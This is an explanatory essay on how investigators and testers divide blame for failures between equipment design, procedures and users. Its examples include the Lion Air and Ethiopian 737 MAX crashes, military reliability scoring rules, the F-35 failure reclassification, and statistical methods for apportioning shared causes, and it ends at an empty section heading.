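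Indonesia's accident investigation committee, KNKT, listed nine contributing factors in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Five concern the design of MCAS, the assumptions behind its certification, a missing warning and the lack of information for pilots. Two concern the repair and installation of the sensor, one concerns the incomplete log, and the last concerns the accident crew's performance. KNKT found that the crew had managed the workload poorly, partly because the situation was difficult and partly because of weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication that instructors had already noted in training.

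KNKT did not rank the nine contributing factors it listed. World of Aviation reproduces the committee's definition of a contributing factor, which is the one international investigators normally use: anything whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is looser than the but-for test, so the crew's performance can be on the list even if nobody knows whether better performance would have saved the aircraft.

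### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about false activations and referred pilots to the runaway stabiliser checklist. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published flight data and a cockpit transcript, which give these times:

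| Minutes and seconds since the stall warning began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column starts to shake, a stall warning that continues almost to the end |
| 0:40 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects |
| About 1:17 | First MCAS activation |
| 1:39 | Second MCAS activation |
| 1:54 | The first officer moves the cutout switches |
| 2:37 | A warning of excessive speed begins |
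| 3:11 | The first officer reports that the trim wheel is not working |
| 4:25 | The captain says "put them up", apparently meaning the cutout switches |
| 4:38 | Last MCAS activation |
| 5:01 | The recording ends |

The crew evidently knew the main step of the checklist, because the first officer proposed the cutout switches by name. Recognising the situation was harder. In an ordinary runaway the stabiliser keeps moving until somebody stops it, whereas MCAS stopped by itself and then started again. The false reading had also set off the stall warning and corrupted the captain's speed display. The display's coloured bands indicated that the aircraft was dangerously slow, while the number beside them indicated that it was getting faster.

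The crew reached the cutout switches about 37 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. This is quick for people working through contradictory warnings close to the ground, but it is 12 times as long as Boeing had assumed a crew would take.

By then the crew could no longer carry out the next step. The stabiliser was about 2.7 units from its correct position, and each unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so the first officer had to turn it about 40 times against the force of the air on the tail. In simulator trials for the bureau's interim report, the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with an error of 2.5 units or more, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots. The captain was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force and could not spare a hand for the wheel. Apparently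 in desperation, the crew restored power to the motor, which let MCAS act again.

### Where the investigators disagree

The Ethiopian bureau named only one probable cause, MCAS acting on a false reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists the bureau's ten contributing factors, all of which concern the design of the system or what Boeing did and failed to do. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-built, objected. The bureau linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's objections instead of appending them, and the NTSB then published them on its own website. The BEA, the French agency that had read out the flight recorders, also objected.

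| Point in dispute | Ethiopian bureau | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The only probable cause | One of two causes | Part of the cause, but the crew's actions also played a role |
| Why the sensor failed | An electrical defect from manufacture | A foreign object, probably a bird | A foreign object, most likely a bird |
| Electric trim | MCAS prevented the crew from restoring trim | Inadequate use was a cause | Insufficient use contributed |
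| Engine thrust | The false reading disrupted the automatic throttle without a warning | Poor management was a cause | Failure to reduce it contributed |
| Preparation of the crew | Boeing's training and manuals were inadequate | The airline had not prepared its crews | The airline had not checked that crews understood the new information |

The objectors have better evidence than the bureau about why the sensor failed. The sensor's maker worked through the possible failures and found that the recorded data matched earlier bird strikes but did not match any internal fault. The bureau relied on a search that found no bird remains, but the search took place eight days later and left out the area beneath the aircraft's position when the sensor failed. The bureau also pointed to earlier electrical faults on the aircraft, but these don't show that an electrical fault broke the sensor. Even if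 a bird did break it, the design is still at fault for letting one broken sensor control the stabiliser.

The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by properly carrying out the existing procedures. The crucial period was before the cutout, when the motor was still connected and the captain could have held the thumb switch until the column felt light. The crew would then have had little trimming left to do by hand with the wheel. He pressed the switch for only two seconds after the first MCAS activation. He held it for nine seconds after the second, which reversed that activation but not the first.

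This is probably right about what could have saved the aircraft, but it does not show that the crew had clear instructions. Boeing's bulletin included a note advising pilots to trim electrically before using the cutout switches, but the checklist and training led them to disconnect a runaway motor at once. In simulator sessions, pilots felt it was instinctive to keep trimming until the force went away, but they were re-enacting a known accident and expected the software to move the stabiliser. Crews who did not know what was coming would have given better evidence. Much of the fault on electric trim therefore lies in the procedures and training.

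The case against the crew is stronger on thrust. The engines stayed at take-off power throughout, and the speed warning sounded for almost two and a half minutes without anyone pulling the thrust levers back. The crew had also skipped steps that would have disconnected the automatic throttle and autopilot. The BEA noted that pilots must memorize the first actions for a stall warning, which include disconnecting both. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot. The BEA suggested this was because the pilots' manual recommends the autopilot in abnormal situations to reduce workload, and because Boeing's bulletin could give the impression that the sensor problem arose only in manual flight. Neither reason explains why nobody reduced the thrust later. The physical struggle, a display that warned of low speed and a first officer with only 300 hours' experience may explain that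 lapse, but they don't show that it had no effect.

The bureau called the activation "unrecoverable". Strictly, the record doesn't support this, because for 2 minutes and 44 seconds after the cutout MCAS could not move the stabiliser, and the aircraft climbed some 4,700 feet. But the crew could not have held the aircraft there for long, and a simulator attempt to land with the same trim error failed.

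The Ethiopian bureau's largest omission is the airline's part in the failure. The BEA found that the airline had sent out the MCAS information only through an electronic document system and had no way to tell whether pilots had read or understood it. The airline is responsible for this fault in doctrine, not Boeing or the two pilots. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, which may bear on why the bureau did not list the fault. The NTSB did list a failure by the airline, but it comes from the country that built and certified the aircraft. Both agencies therefore reached conclusions that suited their own side. KNKT is harder to suspect of this, since it criticised an Indonesian airline and its crew in the same list as Boeing.

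### Hindsight

Anyone who reads about flight 302 knows from the start that the stall warning was false and the stabiliser was the real danger, but the pilots had to find this out. People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They gave volunteers the same evidence about a city that had to decide whether to pay for precautions against a flood. Among volunteers who had to make that decision beforehand, 24% said the precautions were worth taking. Others learned that the city had taken no precautions and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning some of the volunteers who knew about the flood to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

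Telling an investigation board to be fair is therefore unlikely to be enough. Controlling what the judges know works better. For the pump, the investigator could take only the dial readings up to the moment the operator had to choose, mix that record with others from nights when nothing went wrong, and ask operators from another factory what they would do in each case. If 17 out of 20 would have left the pump running, the man on shift made an ordinary decision that turned out badly. If 17 would have stopped it, the difficulty of the situation is not enough to explain his decision.

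Hindsight also affects how people judge designers. Relying on one sensor looks absurd after two crashes. Boeing's choice looks poor even without knowledge of the crashes, because engineers could have asked at the time what would happen if the sensor broke and the software kept activating, and they could have tested that failure with pilots in a simulator.

### When the user really was negligent

An investigator who accepts all this can make the opposite mistake and excuse every error. Almost any error is connected to the equipment in some way, since a designer could nearly always have added another guard, label or alarm. If that made an error design-induced, almost no user error would be the user's fault, and the term would not help anyone decide what to change. To call an error design-induced, the investigator needs evidence that the design made it likely. Other users should make the same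 mistake on that equipment, and users of equipment with a different layout should make it less often, as C-47 crews reportedly did.

Negligence needs separate evidence, and the best sign of it is that the user knew both the rule and the danger, had the time and means to comply, and chose not to. In Reason's scheme, the investigator asks whether the person deliberately broke a workable rule before turning to the substitution test. Suppose an operator logged a casing temperature of 62°C at four in the morning, but the motor's record shows that the pump had seized at half past three. He can't have read the dial. If the rest of the night's entries are also false, and he had wedged the alarm so that it would not wake him, the dial's design does not explain what he did. It would count further against him if operators on other shifts took their readings with the same dial and the same number of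 pumps, or if the foreman had warned him before.

If the foreman had been signing false logs for months, doctrine is also at fault, but the operator is still at fault for writing down readings he had not taken.

A weakness of the substitution test is that common practice is not always a good excuse. If every operator in the trade sleeps through the night shift, an operator who slept while the cellar flooded would pass the test. An American appeals court considered a similar case in 1932, concerning the tug *T. J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Comparing the tugs' captains with other captains would have cleared them, since most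 were no better equipped, but it could not show that the owners had done enough.

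## Classifying failures in a test programme

A long military trial can produce hundreds of failures, and somebody has to classify all of them before the buyer can decide whether the equipment is reliable enough to accept. An accident board can take months to judge one pilot or operator, but armed forces classify trial failures by applying rules they wrote in advance to each one.

*Chargeability* is the assignment of a recorded failure to one source, such as hardware, software, crew or maintenance. It depends on a document called the *failure definition and scoring criteria*. The failure definition sets how badly the equipment must perform before an incident counts as a failure, and the scoring criteria determine which failures count against the equipment. The U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook* (2023) still lists this document among the basic reliability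 engineering activities.

When the rules leave an incident's classification in doubt, the US Army sends it to a *scoring conference*, a meeting of the equipment's user, developer and tester. British forces call the same work *incident sentencing*. The Ministry of Defence's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* (2012), a handbook on reliability and maintainability, covers it in chapter 46, *Data Classification*. A member of the ministry's project team chairs the sentencing committee, and experienced people represent the other interested parties. They choose among causes such as poor design, poor manufacture, inadequate procedures, human error and use beyond the design specification, because each calls for a different remedy.

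The United States and Britain use "chargeability" a little differently. American testers charge a failure to its primary cause. In the British manual, chargeability depends mainly on whether the contractor is responsible for the failure, and the contractor is not normally responsible for equipment that the ministry supplied. If a radio that the ministry bought elsewhere and had the contractor install is faulty, that is an equipment failure, but the contractor usually does not have to pay for it.

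### Why the rules come first

According to the MoD manual, the parties should fully define the criteria before testing starts. Suppose an army is buying the factory's pump, and the contract doesn't mention blocked inlets. Before the trial, neither side knows whether an inlet will block, so both have reason to accept a sensible rule. Once a rag has blocked an inlet and the pump has seized, both sides can work out that the pump passes only if blockages don't count as failures. Even honest people will then find the reading that suits them more convincing.

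The U.S. Army's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008), a guide to analysing reliability tests, has analysts read the scoring criteria before the trial. If the criteria do not define every type of failure completely and precisely, the analysts ask whoever wrote them to clarify.

Common rules also make trials comparable. The British manual recommends a list of precedents, so that a committee will classify later failures of a part the same way as the first. This is quick and consistent, but the committee will repeat a wrong decision until somebody reopens it.

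### Ten steps for a cannon

The U.S. Army's *MIL-C-45975B(AR)* is the specification for the M199, the 155 mm cannon of the M198 howitzer. Its appendix, *Reliability, Availability, Maintainability, Durability Requirements and Reliability Scoring Criteria for Cannon, 155MM*, requires the cannon to average at least 2,100 full-charge rounds between failures, shown with 80% confidence. A typical 48-hour mission uses the equivalent of 100 such rounds, so the cannon should average at least 21 missions between failures.

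To decide what counts as a failure, the scorer takes each incident through ten steps:

| Step | What the scorer does or asks | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the incident, the repair and the time it took | – |
| 2 | Was this a scheduled replacement of a part that had not failed? | Not charged |
| 3 | Did the malfunction result from not following the manuals' procedures or maintenance schedule? | Not charged |
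| 4 | Did it result from abuse, unrealistic operating conditions or an accident? | Not charged |
| 5 | Did it come to light at the initial technical inspection, or was it a fault just beginning that the final inspection found? | Not charged |
| 6 | Was it a fault just beginning that scheduled maintenance on that part corrected, without help from a higher level? | Not charged |
| 7 | Did another reliability failure cause it? | Not charged |
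| 8 | Was there no serious hazard, was performance acceptable, and could the crew still start and stop every mode of operation? | Not charged if all three are true |
| 9 | Could the crew, with its own authorised tools and parts, put it right within five minutes? | Not charged |
| 10 | Is the answer still unclear? | Check the definitions, then refer it to a scoring conference |

In effect, only the failures left after step 9 count against the cannon. The Army used almost the same wording for steps 2 to 9 in another specification, *MIL-C-45978A (AR)*.

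The factory's pump failures show how the steps work. The cracked bearing passes every step and counts against the pump. The seizure under the employer's 95°C rule is excluded at step 3 if the maker's manual gives the limit as 80°C, even though the operator obeyed the rule. The seizure that happened while the operator slept is also excluded at step 3.

The blocked inlet is harder to classify. A scorer could exclude it at step 3, because nobody stopped the pump at 80°C, or call the rag an accident and exclude it at step 4. But the U.S. Army's cannon specification also counts failures that result from unclear instructions as reliability failures. If the manual did not explain how fast a blocked pump heats up, the failure might be charged to the maker. The scorer would probably have to refer the case to a conference.

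Step 3 is the crudest of the ten, because the scorer checks only whether the crew followed the manual, not whether a trained crew could have done better. The provision on unclear instructions does not help when the manual was clear but the controls were confusing.

Step 9 also has odd results. The specification sets a minimum sustained rate of fire of one round every minute and a half, so a five-minute stoppage loses about three rounds of fire. A cannon that jammed for four minutes after every twenty rounds could finish the trial without any charged failures if its crew could clear the jam each time. Read literally, the U.S. Army's steps even excuse some dangerous faults, which was probably not the intent. Step 8 does not excuse a fault that could kill the crew, but step 9 does if the crew can fix it in five minutes.

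Other specifications set limits different from the cannon's five minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-62049G*, which covers vehicles, allows the crew an hour to make a repair. A fault that takes the crew forty minutes to repair would count against the cannon but not against the vehicle.

Users may also ask for an exclusion themselves. At scoring conferences in November 1973, representatives of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command discussed the cannon's obturator pad, which seals the breech against hot gas. Replacing the pads on a schedule would have meant throwing away usable ones, so the representatives preferred to leave each pad in place until it was no longer serviceable and not to count its replacement as a failure. This was a reasonable way to save pads, but it means that the cannon's failure rate doesn't reflect how often a gun crew will have to stop and change one.

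### When a confusing control counts as a failure

The U.S. Army's *MIL-S-62469(AT)* is the specification for a semitrailer used with the Patriot air-defence system. Under its rules, testers count a failure against the trailer if it was "caused by human factors design", meaning a layout that people find hard to use correctly. They also count any trailer incident that would stop the crew from completing an air-defence mission, even without evidence that the hardware failed.

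Suppose a hypothetical trailer has two identical levers side by side, one for the brakes and one for the supporting legs. A soldier who means to release the brakes drops the legs instead and bends them. The cannon's procedure would exclude the incident at step 3 because he departed from the manual, but the trailer's rules would let the testers charge the failure to the layout of the levers.

The U.S. Army's list of failures not chargeable to the trailer includes those caused by misuse, skipped preventive maintenance and operation outside the established requirements. The maker will attribute the bent legs to misuse, and the conference then has to decide whether the design induced the error or the user was careless.

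The trailer's rule is better for a buyer because changing the levers would protect every later crew, but it is harder to apply. A scorer can compare the soldier's actions with the manual in a few minutes, while the conference may need records from several crews to show that the levers misled him.

### What the reliability verdict leaves out

In its test procedure, the U.S. Army divides the usual sources of failure into two groups. The first contains contractor-supplied hardware and software. The second, which it calls "operational", contains crew or operator error, maintenance personnel, technical publications, training, supply support and government-supplied equipment.

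These groups do not match the division between equipment and doctrine. When a government radio burns out, the equipment has failed, but testers put the failure in the operational group because the contractor did not provide the radio. They also put failures caused by unclear manuals in this group, whereas the cannon specification counts them against the cannon. Anyone who takes "operational failures" in a test report to mean "failures by the users" will therefore blame the users for some failures they did not cause.

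The procedure includes a sample table of incidents for three test items, two of one type (A1 and A2) and one of another (B1):

| Charged to | Item | Mission failures | Essential maintenance actions | Unscheduled maintenance actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's hardware | A1 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Contractor's hardware | A2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Contractor's hardware | B1 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Operator or crew | A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
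| Operator or crew | B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maintenance personnel | A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns overlap because every mission failure also requires essential maintenance, and all essential maintenance of this kind is unscheduled. Item A2 therefore had 14 hardware incidents, not 19.

In developmental tests, which check a design before the forces adopt it, analysts typically compare only the contractor's hardware and software failures with the reliability requirement, and report operational failures for information. On that basis, item A1 has no mission failures counted against it, although it did fail on a mission after a maintenance error.

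This practice makes sense because the contractor can't train the Army's mechanics, and a design engineer needs to know which failures a new design would prevent. But a commander who wants to know how many vehicles will be running next month needs a count of failures from all causes. In another of the Army's samples, two vehicles cover 15,002 miles between them with one hardware mission failure. Analysts can be 80% confident that the average distance between failures is at least 5,010 miles. Adding one operational failure cuts this lower bound to 3,505 miles. The vehicles would meet a requirement of 4,900 miles, a figure the Army uses in a sample graph, only if the operational failure were excluded.

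### One disputed failure

A single failure has such a large effect because most trials are short compared with the reliability they are supposed to demonstrate. Suppose an army requires its pumps to run for an average of 500 hours between failures, and wants 90% confidence that they do. It tests several pumps for a total of 2,000 hours. One pump seizes because of a cracked bearing, which everyone attributes to the equipment. Another seizes after a soldier closes the wrong one of two identical valves, and the maker blames the soldier while the soldier's unit blames the valves.

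The analysts calculate a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest average time between failures that the results still make reasonably believable. For a trial that stops at a fixed time, the formula is:

lower bound = 2*T* / χ²

Here *T* is the total test time, and χ² (chi-squared) is a number from a standard statistical table. For 90% confidence, the analyst looks up the 90th percentile with 2*r* + 2 degrees of freedom, where *r* is the number of failures charged.

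| Who is charged with the disputed failure | Failures charged to the pump | χ² | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew | 1 | 7.779 | 4,000 / 7.779 = 514 hours | Passes |
| The equipment | 2 | 10.645 | 4,000 / 10.645 = 376 hours | Fails |

The 514-hour figure can be checked without the table. If the true average time between failures were 514 hours, 2,000 hours of testing would produce 3.89 failures on average. The chance of seeing at most one failure would be e⁻³·⁸⁹ × (1 + 3.89), which is 10%. If the true average were lower, that result would be even less likely.

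With both failures charged, the best single estimate is 2,000 / 2 = 1,000 hours, which is twice the requirement. The pump fails the test because two failures in 2,000 hours leave too much doubt about whether it meets the requirement, not because anyone has shown it to be unreliable. A reader who sees only "failed" in the report could easily think the pump was much worse than it was.

It may therefore be better to extend the test than to keep arguing about how to classify a failure. The U.S. Army procedure sets the minimum test length at 2.3 times the required average if nothing fails and 4.0 times if there is one failure, which is 1,150 and 2,000 hours for this pump. With two failures, the trial would need about 2,661 hours (500 × 10.645 / 2), so the army could run the pumps for another 661 hours and accept them if nothing else failed. However, a pump with a true average of only 500 hours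 would have about a 9% chance of passing the original trial and about 13% if the army allowed the extension, so the parties should agree on the extension beforehand too.

Biased scoring has a larger effect. Suppose the conference wrongly blames the crew for a quarter of all equipment failures. The pump that averages 500 hours will then seem to average 667, and its chance of passing the original 2,000-hour trial rises from 9% to 20%. This can happen without anyone falsifying a record if the developer wins most of the close cases.

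According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), the calculation also depends on the assumptions that each repair makes the item as good as new, that all the test items are alike, and that an item is no more likely to fail when it is old than when it is young. The last assumption is doubtful for a pump, because bearings wear. Running ten pumps for 200 hours each provides 2,000 hours of testing but no evidence about what happens after 200 hours of use. The Council adds that no system has one true average time between failures, because the average changes with the conditions and the way people use the system.

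Often there is too little testing to reach any conclusion. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews major weapons tests independently of the programmes that run them. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers a new radar warning receiver for Army helicopters. The Army flew the receiver for too few hours to assess its reliability on longer missions with statistical confidence, so DOT&E recommended that the Army keep collecting failure data after the receiver enters service.

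### Moving failures from one category to another

The F-35 fighter programme uses a reliability measure that counts only failures the designer can control. In mid-2013 the programme office reclassified broken nut plates, the threaded anchors that hold access panels in place, from "inherent" failures, which are charged to the design, to "induced" failures, which technicians cause through poor handling. Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* reports DOT&E's objection that the measure rose at once, although nobody had improved the aircraft.

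A hypothetical aircraft with 40 inherent and 20 induced failures in 1,000 flight hours averages 25 hours per inherent failure and 16.7 hours per failure of any kind. Reclassifying ten nut plate failures from inherent to induced raises the average per inherent failure to 33.3 hours. The average per failure of any kind stays at 16.7 hours because the total number of failures is the same.

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, replied that the new categories reflected a better understanding of the causes. The programme office agreed, and argued that the old codes had blamed the design for damage done in maintenance. They may have been right about the nut plates. But *Not Ready for Prime Time*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, notes that the inherent failure rate was one of the measures in Lockheed's contract, so the company had an interest in how failures were classified.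 If technicians at many bases kept breaking the same part while following their instructions, calling the damage "induced" would not show that the part was strong enough.

The programme could have made the change without misleading anyone if it had also applied the new category to the earlier failures. Any remaining rise would then have come from the aircraft. Publishing the rate for all causes beside the design-only rate would also have helped, because reclassifying a failure doesn't change the total.

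Leaving failures out is worse, because it distorts both rates. According to Defense-Aerospace, DOT&E also found that analysts had omitted failures of old parts that were due for replacement, while still counting the flight hours of the aircraft that carried them. For example, ten aircraft might fly 100 hours each, two of them with a new actuator. If the new actuators fail twice between them, their true rate is one failure in 100 hours. Dividing the whole fleet's 1,000 hours by those two failures gives one in 500, which makes the new part look five times as reliable as it is.

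### Whether independent raters agree

A scoring conference ends with one classification per failure, which doesn't show how much its members disagreed. To measure disagreement, two people have to classify the same incidents separately, from the same records. Researchers have done this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a widely used scheme for sorting the human causes of accidents, and have reported agreement ranging from good to poor.

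The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two engineers each classify 100 incidents, and each charges 80 to the equipment and 20 to its use:

| | Second engineer: equipment | Second engineer: use |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: equipment | 70 | 10 |
| First engineer: use | 10 | 10 |

The two engineers agreed on 80 of the 100 incidents, but if each had charged 80 incidents to the equipment at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one engineer blamed the use of the equipment in 30 incidents, and both did so in only 10 of those.

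Most incidents in a trial, such as a burnt-out lamp or a snapped spring, are easy to classify, so they raise the percentage agreement between raters even if the raters disagree about harder cases, such as a confusing valve. High agreement also does not mean that the raters are right. Two engineers who both follow step 3 of the cannon procedure exactly will agree that a crew departed from the manual, even if the controls misled the crew.

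It takes little work for a conference to show where its members disagree. The user, the developer and the tester can each classify the incidents before they meet, and the analysts can then calculate the result twice, first with every disputed failure charged to the equipment and then with none of them charged. If the pumps get the same verdict both ways, the disputes don't affect acceptance. If the results are 376 and 514 hours, the members know that the verdict depends on the two valves, which they can then examine.

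## Stating shares when both causes were needed

A scoring conference has to assign each failure to one source. An insurer or a judge may want to divide the responsibility, especially when a pump had a cheap bearing, ran under a rule that let it get too hot, and would have kept going if either the bearing or the rule had been better. Reports then give figures such as "60% equipment, 40% doctrine". Such figures are occasionally measurements, but more often they depend on a rule somebody chose for dividing the failures that both faults produced together, and another rule would have given different shares from the same evidence.

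### Forces on a particle and genes in a plant

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the problem in 1988 with two examples, which Northcott (2006) restates in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*. In the first, gravity and an electric force act on the same particle. Gravity alone would accelerate it by 6 metres per second squared, the electric force alone by 4, and the two together by 10. Gravity adds 6 whether or not the electric force is present, so it makes sense to say that gravity contributed 60% of the acceleration. An experimenter can check this by switching off the electric field.

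Maize cannot grow without both seed and watered soil, so a plant's height is not a sum of separate contributions from genes and environment. Nobody can say how many centimetres came from the genes. One can still ask what difference the genes made, for example whether the plant would have been taller if the farmer had sown another strain in the same soil. The answer depends on which other strain is meant. Sober concluded that science has no single way to apportion causal responsibility.

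The geneticist Richard Lewontin had made a similar point in a 1974 article, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks with it, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who did more.

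An investigator therefore needs to know whether an equipment fault does the same harm under every doctrine. The two-by-two test shows this if there are enough trials to give a failure rate for each combination of equipment and doctrine.

### Four failure rates

Suppose a firm owns thousands of pumps and has measured how many seize in a month:

| | Sound doctrine | Faulty doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Sound equipment | 1% | 4% |
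| Faulty equipment | 3% | 40% |

The equipment fault alone raises the seizure rate from 1% to 3%, and the doctrine fault alone raises it from 1% to 4%. Pumps with both faults seize at a rate of 40%, whereas adding the two separate increases to the base rate would give only 6%. The 34-point difference is the *interaction*, the part of the effect that appears only when both causes are present (40 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 34).

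Pumps with both faults have a failure rate of 40%. Fixing only the equipment would cut the rate to 4%, preventing 90% of the failures. Fixing only the doctrine would cut it to 3%, preventing 92.5%. The two figures sum to 182.5% because most of these failures need both faults, so either repair would prevent them and both figures include them. A factory that blames the equipment for 90% of the failures and a maker that blames doctrine for 92.5% can both be right about what a repair would do, as long as neither treats these figures as shares of a single total.

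The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The equipment fault alone triples the basic rate of 1%, and the doctrine fault alone quadruples it. If pumps with both faults seized at 12%, an engineer comparing ratios would find no interaction (3 × 4 = 12), while one comparing percentage points would find an interaction of six points, because adding the separate increases to the basic rate gives only 6%. At 40%, both would find that the faults together raise the rate more than their separate effects predict.

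### Shares that change with the population

Biologists could not divide a single plant's height between genes and environment, so they asked instead how much of the variation among many plants goes with each factor. The usual technique is the analysis of variance. In Northcott's invented example, a farmer tries three strains of maize with three fertilisers. Changing the fertiliser shifts the average height by up to 60 centimetres and changing the strain by only 10. Squaring the deviations from the average and adding them up gives 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for strain, so fertiliser accounts for about 97% of the variation.

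That 97% depends on the farmer's choice of fertilisers as much as on the plants. If she had tried three similar products that gave average heights of 108, 110 and 112 centimetres, the figure for fertiliser would be 24, and strain would account for 86% of the variation.

Lewontin objected that people take such shares for facts about causes when they hold only for the population studied. The table below shows how much the shares for the pumps can change when each fault becomes more or less common but the four failure rates stay the same, assuming the faults occur independently. The shares are of the variation in failure rates between pumps, rounded to whole numbers.

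| Pumps with faulty equipment | Pumps with faulty doctrine | Equipment's share | Doctrine's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 83% | 8% |

A factor that hardly varies can't account for much variation, however dangerous it is. When nine pumps in ten run under the bad rule, most of the difference between pumps comes from the bearings, and the rule accounts for 11%. Fixing the rule would still prevent more than nine-tenths of the failures in pumps with both faults, so the low share doesn't mean the rule is a minor problem.

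Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase total variation. If every factory in the middle row adopted the faulty procedure, doctrine would no longer vary, but the variance in failure rates would rise from 262.5 to 324 because bearings affect the failure rate much more under that procedure.

Shares of variation can't describe an individual failure. Northcott points out that the height of one maize plant doesn't depend on the heights of the other plants in the table, but the analysis of variance uses all of them.

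### The difference one cause made

Northcott thinks Sober gave up on a common measure too early. He proposes defining a cause's effect as the outcome with that cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, with all other relevant factors held fixed. In *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012), he applies this definition to single events and allows the outcome to be a probability. In a pump with both faults, the cheap bearing raised the chance of seizing by 36 percentage points compared with a sound bearing (40 − 4), and the faulty rule raised it by 37 points compared with a sound rule (40 − 3).

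How much difference a cause made depends on what it is compared with. If a slightly better bearing would have seized 25% of the time under the same rule, using the cheap one instead made a difference of only 15 points. In an example Northcott borrows from Sober, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot made all the difference to whether Moriarty died compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. People who argue about how important the shot was may simply have different alternatives in mind.

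In a dispute over a failed pump, the maker would like to compare it with the worst pump on the market, and an injured customer with the best. A pump that meets the specification is a fairer comparison than either, because both sides accepted the specification before the failure.

Northcott's measure gives 100% of the credit to every condition the outcome could not have happened without, so it doesn't produce shares. This is inconvenient for anyone who has to report a single percentage. But "36 points and 37 points, and these do not add" is a better finding than most percentages, because others can check it by repeating the tests.

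It also allows a cautious ranking of the causes. Doctrine has the larger effect by one point, whether one removes a fault from a pump that has both (37 against 36) or adds a fault to a sound pump (3 against 2). If the firm had tested 1,000 pumps with each single fault, that difference would reflect 40 seizures against 30, a gap that chance could easily produce.

### The Shapley split

Sometimes the shares do have to sum to the total, as when two insurers must split one bill. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the best-known rule for this in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. To apply it to the pumps, an analyst would start with no faults, add them one at a time in every possible order, and average what each fault added.

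| Order | Points added by equipment | Points added by doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault first | 2 (from 1% to 3%) | 37 (from 3% to 40%) |
| Doctrine fault first | 36 (from 4% to 40%) | 3 (from 1% to 4%) |
| Average | 19 | 20 |

The two averages sum to 39 points, the whole excess over the basic 1%. With only two causes, the rule gives each one its separate effect plus half the interaction (2 + 17 and 3 + 17).

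Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares sum to the whole excess.
- A factor that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Two factors with identical effects get equal shares.
- If somebody splits the failures into separate lists and divides each list, the results add up to the division of the combined list.

The last condition rules out an attractive alternative, dividing the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which would give equipment 15.6 points and doctrine 23.4. Suppose the firm counts daytime and night-time seizures separately and finds that the equipment fault alone adds only daytime ones, the doctrine fault alone adds only night-time ones, and the interaction falls equally on both. The proportional rule would then give equipment all 19 points of the daytime excess and doctrine all 20 points of the night-time excess. The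 same failures would therefore produce different shares depending on whether the firm counted daytime and night-time seizures together or separately.

Consistency is a good reason to use Shapley's rule for splitting bills. It isn't evidence about pumps. Other people could reasonably charge the whole interaction to whichever fault arrived last. If the factories had always run hot and nothing much went wrong until a batch of cheap bearings came in, most owners would blame the bearings. Every row of the next table fits the same four failure rates:

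| Rule for dividing the interaction | Equipment | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Half each (Shapley) | 49% | 51% |
| In proportion to the separate effects | 40% | 60% |
| All to the equipment fault, because it came last | 92% | 8% |
| All to the doctrine fault, because it came last | 5% | 95% |

The choice between the rows depends on what the parties think is fair. More testing would not help, since nobody disputes the rates.

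The shares under Shapley's rule also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. Suppose a failure requires a cheap bearing, a high temperature limit and infrequent readings together. An investigator who lists three causes will give each a third, so the factory's procedure gets two-thirds. One who counts the limit and the readings as a single cause will give the procedure half. A maker who wants a smaller share therefore has a reason to split the factory's procedure into as many causes as possible.

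### Shares for a failure that has already happened

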